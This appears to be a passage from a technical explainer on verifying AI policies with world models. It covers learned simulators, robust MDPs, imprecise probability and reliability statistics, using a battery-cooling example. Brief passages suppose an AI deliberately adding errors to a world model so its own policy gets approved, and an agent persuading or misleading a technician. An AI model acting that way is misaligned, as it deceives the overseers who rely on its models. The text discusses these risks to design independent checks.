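The engineers who built the battery's physics simulator could test its parts one at a time. They could measure a cell's resistance on a bench, and the law that relates current to heat has support from countless other experiments. When engineers simplify such a simulator to make it faster, they can sometimes also calculate in advance how far off a particular prediction may be. According to *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), simplified linear models of physics have long come with such bounds, but no accepted method provides one for a neural network. (These bounds usually measure the distance from the full simulator, so they don't cover the full simulator's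 own errors.)

A neural network trained on temperature logs has no separate parts to test, so engineers can only compare its predictions with measurements. This is especially hard for the networks that some developers now use to test self-driving cars, which take recent camera images and a planned route and generate the video that the camera would record. There is usually no real video to compare with the generated one, because no real car took that route at that moment. Engineers ordinarily use a trusted simulator to test an untrusted policy, but Oefinger and colleagues point out that here the simulator is also unproven. A test driver can follow the same route in a real car, so they go too far in calling the gap between such a simulator and reality "immeasurable", and their own highest standard requires a comparison of this kind. But each comparison covers one route in one place, and the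 network contains no known law that would justify extending the result to other places.

A program written by a language model is easier to examine, because an expert can read it line by line. But the language model may have written equations that are wrong for this battery, so the expert still has to check them.

### Five levels for learned simulators

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a learned simulator should pass before anyone accepts its evaluation of a policy as safety evidence. These levels are unrelated to the six levels of world model in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper.

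| Level | What the developer shows | What a verdict is then worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | The generated video looks realistic | Nothing as evidence |
| L1 | Different actions produce correspondingly different videos | Still nothing, since the reactions may be wrong |
| L2 | Reactions match real behaviour within a declared range of conditions and length of run, and the simulator refuses inputs outside it | It is valid inside that range |
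| L3 | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure at or beyond the edge of the range | Verdicts outside the range still don't count, but failures there are visible |
| L4 | Inside the range, results in the simulator correlate with results in reality | It counts as safety evidence inside the range |

The declared range at L2 resembles a validation domain, except that its limits depend on what the training data contained. Oefinger and colleagues say that nobody yet has a method that works across different kinds of robot for defining this range and reliably detecting inputs outside it.

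They tried the lower levels on two driving simulators that anyone can download, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. Each had to generate 400 clips of a car carrying out commanded manoeuvres, such as a left curve or a stop. A separate neural network then inferred from each clip which manoeuvre the car had performed and what path it had taken.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
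| The same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Clips showing the commanded manoeuvre (12.5% by chance) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Clips ending within 3 m of the commanded end point | 8% | 28% |
| Longest tested time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produces better images but Epona follows instructions better, so a developer who chose by image quality would pick the wrong simulator for testing a policy. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers scored existing Vista clips but generated the Epona clips themselves, using a converter for the commands. Two simulators are also too few to show how often rankings by image quality and by following instructions disagree. But the gap in path error, about 2.2 m, is well above the measuring network's 0.77 m error on real videos.

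More worryingly, the better simulator showed the commanded manoeuvre in barely half of its clips. The limit of 1.8 m is also generous, because it is half the width of an American traffic lane, and a car that far off centre would have half its body in the next lane. Averaging over 400 clips also hides the worst ones. Neither simulator reached L2, because the test compared the generated path with the command instead of with the motion of a real car, and included no check for unfamiliar inputs.

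Even L4 would not be enough for the battery's guarantee. Suppose the violation rate in a simulator is exactly one thousandth of the true rate for every policy. The simulator's results correlate perfectly with reality, so an operator could safely use it to choose the best of several policies. But a policy with one violation in a million simulated days would really have one in a thousand days.

### Proofs that use a learned camera

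Researchers have also begun to run formal verifiers on learned models. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a car that must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One neural network estimates the distance from a camera image, and another sets how hard the car brakes. A learned image generator replaces the camera so the verifier can check the system on every image the generator can produce.

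Akinwande and colleagues divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an older black-and-white image generator, their verifier settled every cell, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 that contained at least one failed run. The best earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. But the generator imitated the camera poorly. It reproduced the average brightness of a scene but lost most of its structure, scoring 0.449 on a similarity scale where identical images score 1. With a better colour generator, which scored 0.823, the verifier has settled over 80% of the cells so far. The researchers state that no formal guarantee connects either result to a real camera. The images they used for comparison came from a driving simulator.

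Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, add a measured error bound to a proof of this kind. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network to draw the camera image that belongs to each physical state, using 10,000 pairs of states and images.
2. Compute every state that the system can reach within 20 time steps if the controller sees the drawn images.
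3. Run the original system and the learned version from the same random starting points and record the largest gap between them in each run. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns these gaps into a limit that a new run will respect with a probability of at least 95%.
4. Widen the computed set of final states by that limit and check that it still lies inside the goal.

They tried this on three standard control problems. Without the error bound, the verifier certified 96% of the successful starting cells for a car climbing a hill, 93% for a pendulum and 85% for a cart balancing a pole. With the bound, these figures fell to 94%, 65% and 13%. The figure for the pole fell most because a small error in the pole's angle grows at every step, like a temperature error when the growth factor L is above 1. The verifier never certified a cell in which a test run failed.

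This does link a learned model to the system it imitates, but it depends on several assumptions. New runs must start from the same distribution as the measured ones, with the same controller and the same kind of images. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains that changing the controller shifts the distribution behind the bound, so an improved policy needs new measurements. The 95% also applies to a random starting point in the whole region, not to each cell. The pole's region has 3,600 cells, so if the starting points are spread evenly, every run from about 180 of them could exceed the limit without violating the 95% bound. The original system was itself a computer simulation with rendered images.

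A failure allowance of 5% is also 50,000 times the battery operator's. A later version of the paper omits the bound, certifies only the learned system, and leaves the connection to the original system for future work.

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) use measured errors during planning. In *Pixels to Proofs*, a robot plans inside a learned model, with safety margins based on the model's errors on held-out data. The robot may only make plans that stay in a region covering most of that data. This reduces the risk of unfamiliar situations, but the guarantee still assumes that errors during operation are statistically interchangeable with those in the held-out data.

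Learning less of the model is often better. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) keep the known equations of motion and don't model the camera. They measure the error in the network's position estimates, and the verifier allows for errors of that size. This works if the controller acts on those estimates rather than directly on the images. For the battery, the equivalent would be to keep the heat-flow equations and measure only the error of the temperature sensors.

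### Programs as world models

A code world model is a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have a language model write such programs from plain-language rules. They accept a program if it has the right form and runs in a test environment without breaking the declared invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. For the battery, an invariant might be that the charge stays between 0 and 100%. A second language model can also review the program.

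They tested the method on three small worlds whose true rules they had written themselves, including one about a software team's backlog and bugs. The accepted programs reproduced all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly, while a language model that predicted each next state directly made at least one mistake in every run. The programs also correctly answered every question about values ten times larger than usual. A neural network trained on 10,000 examples got none of these right.

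Code can stay accurate over many steps because it applies the same rule each time. If the rule is right in every state that can occur, the thousandth step is as accurate as the first. A predictor that can err at every step is less likely to stay exact the more steps it predicts.

But a program applies a wrong rule as consistently as a right one. A battery program that gives old cells the resistance of new ones will run for 1,440 steps without a glitch and underestimate the temperature all day. Both this program and one in which fans never fail can keep the charge between 0 and 100% despite their errors. When Schwoebel and colleagues ran tests with a small, weak language model, every program passed the acceptance checks, but none followed the true rules in all cases. They describe a world with subtly wrong rules as a "confidently-wrong teacher" for any AI trained on it, and say that the remaining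 error lies in the specification and in perception, the step that turns observations into the program's state. Errors in those two places matter most for a safety guarantee.

Being able to read the code is therefore more useful than being able to run it exactly, but the reader still has to think to look for what is missing, as with any model that experts audit.

### How faithful are the models that AI writes?

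Schwoebel and colleagues gave their language models the rules, but Djaffal and colleagues tested the harder task of turning a description of a situation into a formal model. In the main part of the study, five language models each modeled nine simple games three times, producing 135 formal models. Each formal model had to list the players, the states, the possible actions and the probabilities of what happens next. The researchers had written a reference model for every game.

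Of the 135 models, 134 passed the mechanical checks, such as whether the program runs and whether the probabilities add up to 1. Only 28 matched the reference exactly.

For the others, the researchers measured partial agreement. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that appears in the generated model, and precision is the share of the generated model's structure that appears in the reference. The F1 score combines them:

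F1 = 2 · coverage · precision / (coverage + precision).

Suppose the reference has 10 transitions and a language model writes 40, of which 8 match. Coverage is 0.8, precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.32. An ordinary average would be 0.5, but F1 stays closer to the lower value, so a model can't score well by listing every transition it can. The actual scoring also accounts for probabilities and final states. The average F1 in the study was 0.366. Since the 28 exact matches score 1, the rest average about 0.2.

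| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Average F1 | Exact matches out of 27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

Coverage is higher than precision in every row, so the main error was added structure. In one game, the reference has two possible bids and the description ruled out inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a version with four bids and 101 states.

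If a language model adds a nonexistent backup fan to the world model, the verifier may approve a policy that relies on it. Adding a fan failure that can't happen is less dangerous, because it only makes the battery's guarantee more conservative than necessary.

In open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, Djaffal and colleagues found that omissions were the more common error. Four of the five language models included only 21–38% of the features the researchers expected, although most of what they did include was expected. An automated checklist of each situation's important elements did little to detect such differences, and all 135 models of the games passed it.

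The low scores probably exaggerate the problem. One person may use three states to describe a game and another ten, and both can be right, but the scoring penalises the difference. Agreement varied more between games than between language models, which Djaffal and colleagues take as a sign that some descriptions allow several reasonable models. The scores also depend heavily on the method of comparison. A simpler method, based on lists of features, gave the same five language models averages between 0.52 and 0.82, though Claude Opus 5 was still last.

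In another respect, the scores may be too generous, because the comparison covers only the first three steps of each game, so two models that first differ at the fourth step count as a match. The researchers also turned off the language models' ability to reason before answering, so the results may understate what these systems can do. Human reviewers have not yet judged which differences are real mistakes. The study therefore doesn't give a reliable error rate for AI-written models, but it is good evidence that mechanical checks are a poor test of whether a model is faithful.

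### Stronger AI and independent checks

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse. The agents would also measure how much those models simplify and correct them with experience. There are good reasons to expect stronger AI to help. Fan failure, for example, is common enough that any maintenance manual mentions it, and an AI that has read thousands of manuals may well list more possible failures than a tired engineer would. The engineer can then check the list, which is much easier than coming up with it.

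The results above are weak evidence against this hope. Llama 3.3, one of the older language models in the study, had more exact matches than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. But reasoning was off and the score penalises detail, so the difference may reflect style as much as ability.

A better reason for caution is that no program can check a world model the way a small program can check every step of a proof, whoever wrote it. For example, no program can confirm that a model lists everything that might overheat a battery.

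Asking an AI to review its own world model is a poor substitute for independent review. Suppose an AI leaves out fan failures in one model out of ten. If an independent reviewer misses the omission one time in ten, it remains in only 1% of the models. But if the same AI does the review, it may overlook the fans for the same reason it left them out, and the figure could stay near 10%. Using a different company's AI may not help much if both learned from similar texts. In Djaffal and colleagues' study, all five language models tended to do badly on the same games. The researchers attribute this to the game descriptions, but weaknesses shared by the language models would produce the same pattern.

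Any policy chosen using a flawed world model may do well in that model because of its errors. The risk is greater if one AI writes both the model and the policy, because an AI trying to get a particular policy approved could add such errors on purpose.

A useful check on an AI's world model has to draw on something the AI didn't produce. The best source is a test of the equipment itself. If engineers record the AI's predictions before the test and the AI has no access to the results, a wrong prediction counts against the model no matter who wrote it. For situations too rare or dangerous to test, engineers can write reference models by hand for a sample of cases, as Djaffal and colleagues did, or have people who haven't seen the AI's model list what could go wrong.

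Such checks will often produce several plausible models that disagree, for example about how much heat old cells give off at full power. The verifier can require the policy to be safe in all of them, so the operator doesn't have to choose one.

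## Proving safety for a whole set of possible worlds

If the battery's engineers have five plausible models, the verifier can check each one, and the operator can go by the worst result. But most uncertainty is about values within a range, such as a failure rate. Even one uncertain rate gives infinitely many models, and a real battery has dozens of uncertain rates. Since the 1970s, researchers have developed methods that cover all of these models in one calculation. The guarantee then holds if the real battery matches any model in the set, even if nobody knows which one.

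### Ranges instead of single probabilities

The simplest such set is an interval Markov decision process, which gives each transition probability as a range. A robust Markov decision process is more general, because its set of possible transition tables can have any shape. For instance, the set could include only tables in which one probability is twice another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes both as a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent, "nature". The agent picks actions, and nature picks the probabilities in the set that are worst for the agent.

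For a fixed policy, let Vₙ(s) be the highest probability of a violation within n minutes of state s that nature can bring about. The verifier computes it in steps:

1. With no minutes left, V₀(s) is 1 if a cell is above 45 °C and 0 otherwise.
2. To add a minute, the verifier takes each state that isn't yet a violation and looks for the allowed probabilities p that make the average risk over the next states s′ as large as possible: Vₙ₊₁(s) = max Σ p(s′) · Vₙ(s′). Violating states keep the value 1.
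3. After 1,440 rounds, the largest value among the states in which a day can begin is the daily bound.

Suilen and colleagues write the formula for rewards, where the worst case is a minimum instead of a maximum.

With ranges, the maximum in the second step is easy to find. Suppose again that the hottest cell is at 41 °C and the agent charges at full power.

| Temperature a minute later | Allowed probability | Later risk of a violation, per million | Nature's choice |
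| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 °C | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 42 °C | 0.5 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 43 °C | 0.1 to 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 |

The verifier starts with the lowest allowed probabilities, which add up to 0.7. It then distributes the remaining 0.3, starting with the most dangerous state. It adds 0.2 to the probability of 43 °C, which brings it to its upper limit, and the last 0.1 to that of 42 °C. The risk is 0.1 · 1 + 0.6 · 2 + 0.3 · 10 = 4.3 in a million, compared with 2.6 for the original model's probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. These worst-case probabilities match the real battery's behaviour in the earlier comparison, where the original model was wrong by 0.2, so a proof for these ranges would have covered that battery.

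A proof certificate needs only one change. For every state, the checker confirms that the weighted average of the table entries is no larger than the state's own entry under the worst-case probabilities among the possible worlds, not just under a single world's probabilities.

### Why nature chooses separately in each state

The recursion finds the worst probabilities for each state separately. This gives the exact worst case if the set is "rectangular", meaning that it contains every combination of the probabilities it allows in each state. Interval models are always rectangular because the ranges in one state don't depend on the probabilities in other states. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) treats them as a special case of rectangular models.

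Real unknowns are often linked. Suppose nobody knows how well the battery's container insulates. Poor insulation lets in heat on a hot afternoon, while good insulation traps the battery's own heat in the evening. With the poorest possible insulation, the risk is one in a million in the afternoon and zero in the evening. With the best, the risks are reversed, and for anything in between, they add up to one in a million. Every possible container therefore meets the operator's limit. But a rectangular set also includes worlds that combine a poorly insulated afternoon with a well-insulated evening, so the bound is two in a million and the certificate fails.

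This error is on the safe side, because the larger set still includes every real container. Ou and Bi (2024), in their review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, note that rectangular sets have a reputation for such conservatism. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that if sets can instead have any shape, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that does it quickly for every large model. The proof uses links between nature's choices to encode a well-known hard problem, deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once.

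### A pump with an uncertain failure rate

Suppose the operator replaces the battery's fans with liquid cooling, which depends on a single pump, and a cell overheats whenever the pump fails. The engineers know only that the probability of failure is between 0 and 10⁻⁶ per minute, or at worst about one failure every two years. Nature picks 10⁻⁶ every minute, and the daily bound from the pump alone is

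1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1440 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻³.

This is over 1,400 times the operator's limit, though the real pump may be far better than that. To meet the limit, the engineers would have to show the failure probability is below 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per minute, or one failure in 2,700 years.

If nothing is known about the pump, its probability of failure could be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the worst case it fails in the first minute, so the upper bound on the probability of an unsafe outcome is 1. That bound is sound, but it holds for every battery, so it doesn't show that this one is safe.

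(Suilen and colleagues' definition excludes a range that starts at 0 and ends above it, because such ranges complicate calculations without a time limit. A one-day bound avoids the complication, since the recursion just runs 1,440 times.)

The engineers can narrow the range by collecting data on pumps. If their method of choosing a set captures the real model 99% of the time, the worst-case guarantee holds at least 99% of the time, as Grand-Clément points out. They can also make the range matter less by changing the policy so that the agent stops charging whenever the coolant stops flowing. If an idle battery stays cool without the pump, a pump failure no longer overheats anything. The verifier can then prove the original limit of one in a million even with a range of 0 to 1, provided the flow sensor works.

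A set of models can also give a tighter bound than the coupling argument, in which any divergence between the model and the battery counts as a violation. For the omitted fan failures, that argument added 274 in a million per day to the bound. If the models instead include a state for a failed fan, with a failure rate of up to once in ten years and a one-in-ten chance of overheating after a failure, the worst case adds only 27 in a million, which is the true figure. But this works only for failures that somebody has included in the models. If no model in the set has a state for a failed fan, widening the ranges for the other probabilities may not cover the omission.

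Grand-Clément describes a less pessimistic set, called "lightning does not strike twice", in which the true probabilities may depart from the modeller's best estimate only a limited number of times in a run. Suppose the pump normally fails with probability 10⁻¹⁰ per minute, but this can rise to 10⁻⁶ for at most ten minutes a day. The bound on the pump's daily failure probability then drops from 1,439 in a million to about 10 in a million. The verifier can still work one minute at a time if the state counts the departures so far. However, the ten-minute limit is a new claim about the pump, and it would be wrong if a worn bearing raised the risk all afternoon.

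### Sound over-approximation

An interval model is a sound over-approximation if its ranges contain all the real probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal condition for a closely related idea, a sound abstraction, in which a coarse model stands in for a detailed one. Let f be the detailed model, which gives a probability distribution over the next state, and let g be the coarse model. A relation a links each detailed state to the coarse states that can represent it. The abstraction is sound if

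f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

which they intend to be read from left to right, judging by how they define the three parts. Running the detailed model for a step and then translating the result into coarse terms must give nothing that the coarse model doesn't allow when one translates first and then runs it.

Suppose, for example, that the coarse battery model rounds temperatures down to whole degrees, so both 41.1 °C and 41.9 °C become 41 °C. At full power, the probability of reaching 42 °C within a minute might be 0.3 from the lower temperature and 0.9 from the higher one. The coarse model can't distinguish these cases, so it has to allow the whole range from 0.3 to 0.9, even if the detailed model is exactly right. (The printed formula has g return a single distribution, but the paper's general definition of a world model allows a set, which suits this example better.) The specification also has to be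 translated to whole degrees. The coarse model must count 45 °C as a violation, because a cell at 45.3 °C violates the specification and is rounded down to 45 °C.

If the condition holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, and a bound proved in the coarse model applies to the detailed one. The verifier can therefore work with a few thousand states instead of an astronomical number. But the condition compares two mathematical descriptions. Someone has to write f down before anyone can prove that g is a sound abstraction of it, and whether f describes the real battery is still an empirical question.

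### Starting from physics

The most ambitious answer is to take f from the basic laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that although physics is unfinished, the best current theories are completely accurate in some domains. Nobody has a settled theory of quantum gravity, for example, but its effects appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would also require that the system never leave the domains where the theories are known to work. This resembles the rule that kept the battery inside its validation domain, but the domain here is much larger.

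They name the amount of computation as one of the main challenges. A battery cell contains more than 10²⁴ atoms, so a verifier could only use a much coarser model, and each step from atoms to chemistry to temperatures would need its own proof of soundness.

They acknowledge that starting conditions, such as the state of human cells, have to come from data, which seems a more serious limit on what the guarantee is worth. Physics restricts how a given state can develop, but not which states the system might start in.

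If the set includes every physically possible battery cell, for example, it includes defective cells that catch fire with the power off, so the bound is 1. The engineers can exclude these cells only by using factory inspection records, so a proof that starts from the laws of physics still relies on quality control.

### People as a source of non-determinism

People are harder to describe than cells, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest allowing a range of behaviour instead of predicting it, an approach known as non-determinism. The model gives a class of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them.

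Critics ask how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. People can do almost anything, including things an AI talks them into, so if the set of possible worlds covers everything they might do, it may be impossible to prove anything.

Advocates reply that a narrow specification needs only a coarse model. They suggest that a verifier could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body. It could compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a safety check. But the list of surface proteins comes from studies of human cells, so the completeness of the set again depends on data rather than physics.

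We can apply both arguments to the battery. Suppose a technician works on site, and a control panel has buttons for switching off the pump, requesting a charge and stopping the battery. The agent refuses to charge whenever the coolant isn't flowing. We assume that bypassing the agent always overheats a cell.

| What the model lets the technician do | Daily bound |
| --- | --- |
| Press any button at any time | 1 in a million |
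| Also bypass the agent, with a probability of up to 10⁻⁶ per minute | About 1,440 in a million |
| Also bypass the agent at will | 1 |

The advocates are right if the technician can only press buttons. The proof then covers every sequence of buttons, including any that the agent could persuade the technician to press, so the model doesn't have to include the technician's psychology. But if the technician can bypass the agent, the guarantee depends on how often that happens. A rate of 10⁻⁶ per minute might come from years of experience with technicians, but no AI was trying to influence them. The operator would do better to lock the bypass than to study technicians.

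The critics are right about a different specification, which requires that no message from the agent mislead the technician. If the model allows any reaction to any message, even "good morning" could mislead the technician, so only an agent that sends no messages can be proved safe. To rule out absurd reactions, the modeller needs a theory of what misleads people, which the coarse model was supposed to avoid. Some advocates accept this limit and recommend the approach for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots.

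### When two parts share an unknown

Many systems combine risks that have known probabilities with others that don't. Suppose the operator adds a backup pump, so that a cell overheats only if both pumps fail on the same day. Both pumps come from the same batch, and the probability that the batch is bad is somewhere between 0 and 2%. Each pump in a bad batch fails with probability 10⁻⁴ per minute, independently of the other, and we assume that pumps in a good batch never fail.

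| How the model treats the batch | Bound on both pumps failing on the first day |
| --- | --- |
| Each pump has the highest average failure rate, 2 × 10⁻⁶ per minute | 8 in a million |
| Both pumps depend on one batch, which is bad with a probability of up to 2% | 360 in a million |
| Each pump may have any failure rate up to 10⁻⁴ per minute | 18,000 in a million |

Averaging the rates gives a dangerously low figure because a bad batch affects both pumps. Assuming the worst rate for each pump separately is safe, but the result is 50 times too high. Grand-Clément shows that averages are enough when the probabilities are drawn afresh at every step. When they are drawn once and then stay fixed, as with a batch, finding the best policy is intractable in general, even with two candidate models.

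ARIA's programme funds research on describing such cases. According to its web page, the programme asked its theory teams for languages that represent different sources of uncertainty and soundly over-approximate many kinds of systems. Sam Staton at Oxford leads one of the projects. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) proposes naming every unknown, so that two parts of a model share an unknown exactly when they use the same name. It proves that combining models this way never gives looser bounds than an earlier method, which kept only the set of possible distributions and did not record which unknowns were shared.

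*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026), written with support from ARIA, turns the idea into a small programming language. A program can flip ordinary coins, whose probabilities are known, and "Knightian" coins, whose probabilities aren't. For the pumps, a modeller would flip one coin named "batch", with a probability between 0 and 2%, and make both pumps depend on the result. In one of the paper's examples, a robot tries to move forward twice, and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The program calculates that the robot reaches its goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81.

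Sometimes an unknown doesn't affect the result. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find the car behind one of them. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. We don't know which door the host prefers to open when both of the others hide goats, but the program calculates that switching wins with probability exactly 2/3 whatever the preference. A verifier that can detect this saves engineers from measuring unknowns that don't affect safety.

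Finding an exact answer takes more computation as the number of unknowns grows, because the program checks every combination of their extreme values. For k unknowns there are 2^k combinations, or about a million for 20 unknowns. Liell-Cock and Staton cite a proof that no method is likely to avoid this growth in general. They offer a faster, single-pass method that always gives a sound bound but doesn't track which unknowns are shared. In one example, it puts an average score between −5 and 5 when the average is exactly 0.

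Another method searches for the worst case by adjusting the unknowns a little at a time. It can get stuck before it finds the worst case, so a verifier can't use the result as an upper bound on risk. The search is still useful before a long proof attempt, because finding a single model in the set that breaks the limit shows that no such proof exists.

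## Bounding model error from observations

A verifier can prove a policy safe for a range of failure rates. Engineers often estimate that range by observing the equipment, and the longer they observe it, the narrower the range can be.

### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p, the probability of no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N, which is about 5% when p is 3/N. So if N trials produce no failures, the failure probability is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

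Keeping the battery's daily bound near one in a thousand required a model error of at most about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per minute. To show that an unmodelled event is that rare, the engineers need 3/(7 × 10⁻⁷), or about 4.3 million, minutes (8.2 years) without one.

They could also ignore the model and run the battery under the new policy. By the same rule, 3,000 days without a violation would support a bound of one in a thousand per day. That is also 8.2 years, so the model saves no time. The two times match because turning ε into a daily risk multiplies it by roughly the number of minutes in a day, and each day of testing supplies that many minutes of data.

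A single failure greatly increases the observation time needed to support the same bound. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the unknown probability of a safe run a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution when k of N runs have failed. With k = 0, this gives the rule of three. One violation in 3,000 days raises the 95% bound from 1.0 to about 1.6 in a thousand, and the engineers would need about 4,700 days in all, or 13 years, to bring it back to 1.0.

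The rule also works only for events that somebody can recognise, such as a dead fan. If the model gives a rise to 43 °C a probability of 0.1 and the real probability is slightly different, observing a single minute can't reveal the error. Estimating a probability near 0.1 to within 0.01 takes about 3,500 minutes in that state with that action, and estimating it to within 7 × 10⁻⁷ would take about 1.3 million years.

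### When a model saves testing time

A model saves observation time when there is separate evidence for each of its parts. The battery's fans fail once in ten years and one failure in ten overheats a cell, so someone watching a single battery would wait about a century to see a fan failure overheat a cell. But a maintenance company that looks after 1,000 similar sets of fans would see about 100 failures in a year, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 20%. The engineers can then test how often a failure overheats a cell by switching off the battery's fans. In 300 tests, about 30 would overheat a cell, enough to estimate that probability to within about a third. The model combines the two estimates to calculate how often fan failures will overheat a cell.

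The engineers would have to repeat the tests with the fans off for a new policy, since a policy that charges the cells harder leaves them warmer. They could keep using the company's data if the new policy doesn't wear the fans out by running them faster. They would also have to assume that the company's fans are like theirs.

Theory can similarly extend evidence. The heat from a resistor grows with the square of the current, so we can use measurements at a few currents to predict the heat at other currents, as long as the resistance stays the same.

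A world model therefore adds value when engineers can reuse the evidence for it with other policies, devices or conditions, or when the model comes from well-tested theory. If the only evidence for the model is a long run of one battery under one policy, they might as well rely on that run directly.

### The limits of reliability testing

The same problem arises in aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

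Some engineers hoped to do better with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as people remove its bugs. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs. In the first, removing six bugs had cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. To reach the required level, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The figures for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

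Some slow systems can be tested faster than real time, since a computer can process a day's inputs in seconds. The agent's software could be tested this way, but the heating of physical cells can't be sped up like this. If a simulator replaces the cells, the tests give evidence about how the policy behaves in the simulator but don't reduce the simulator's own error.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. For one who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of surviving a further time t after a clean period t₀ is

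t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 3,000 clean days, the battery has only an even chance of another 3,000. The operator's limit of one in a million per day implies an even chance of lasting 1,900 years, so this observer would want to see 1,900 clean years before accepting that the battery meets the limit.

An observer with strong prior beliefs needs less testing, but most of the confidence comes from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the test lasts a thousand hours. The observer essentially has to believe the system meets that requirement before the test starts. A developer's good record doesn't justify such a belief. If ten out of ten earlier projects succeeded, and the observer had no prior opinion, the probability that the next one succeeds is only 11/12.

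Engineers can test physical equipment under more stress than it will meet in use, for example by running the cells at 120% of full power, and infer that it will withstand less. This inference assumes that more power always means more heat. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable measure of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs.

They also suggest designing the surroundings so that no complex component has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand. In the battery example, 3,000 days without a failure support an upper bound of one in a thousand per day on the agent's failure probability. Similarly, 3,000 successful trips of a separate cut-off switch support a bound of one in a thousand per trip for the switch. The trips take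 about a week at three minutes each. If the agent and the switch fail independently, these bounds imply that a cell overheats on at most one day in a million.

The assumption that the two fail independently is weak, because a heatwave could disrupt both. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separately written programs for the same task failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

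### Conformal prediction

The rule of three uses only whether each run failed. Conformal prediction, which some verifiers of learned models already use, also takes account of how far each prediction was off. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain the method for autonomous systems. Applied to the battery, it has four steps:

1. Fix the model and the policy.
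2. Run the battery for K days. Give each day a score, here the largest amount by which any cell was hotter than predicted.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Use that value as the error band for a new day.

If the new day comes from the same conditions as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the k smallest with a probability of at least 1 − α. This holds regardless of the model's accuracy or the shape of its errors, but a poor model produces a wide band.

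For a 99.9% band, α is 0.001, and the engineers need at least 999 days, or 2.7 years. With 999 days, k is 999, so the band is the largest score. With 998 days, k would still be 999, but there would be only 998 scores. If the largest score is 2 °C and the verifier proves that the predicted peak stays below 43 °C, the real peak exceeds 45 °C on at most one day in a thousand. To lower that limit to one day in a million, they would need 999,999 days.

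Conformal prediction needs only 999 days here, compared with 3,000 for the rule of three, because it provides a weaker guarantee. Its 99.9% is an average over all the sets of 999 days that the engineers might have recorded, and some of those sets contain mostly easy days. For about one set in twenty, the resulting band has a true miss rate above three in a thousand. To be 95% sure that this particular band has a miss rate of at most one in a thousand, the engineers still need about 3,000 days.

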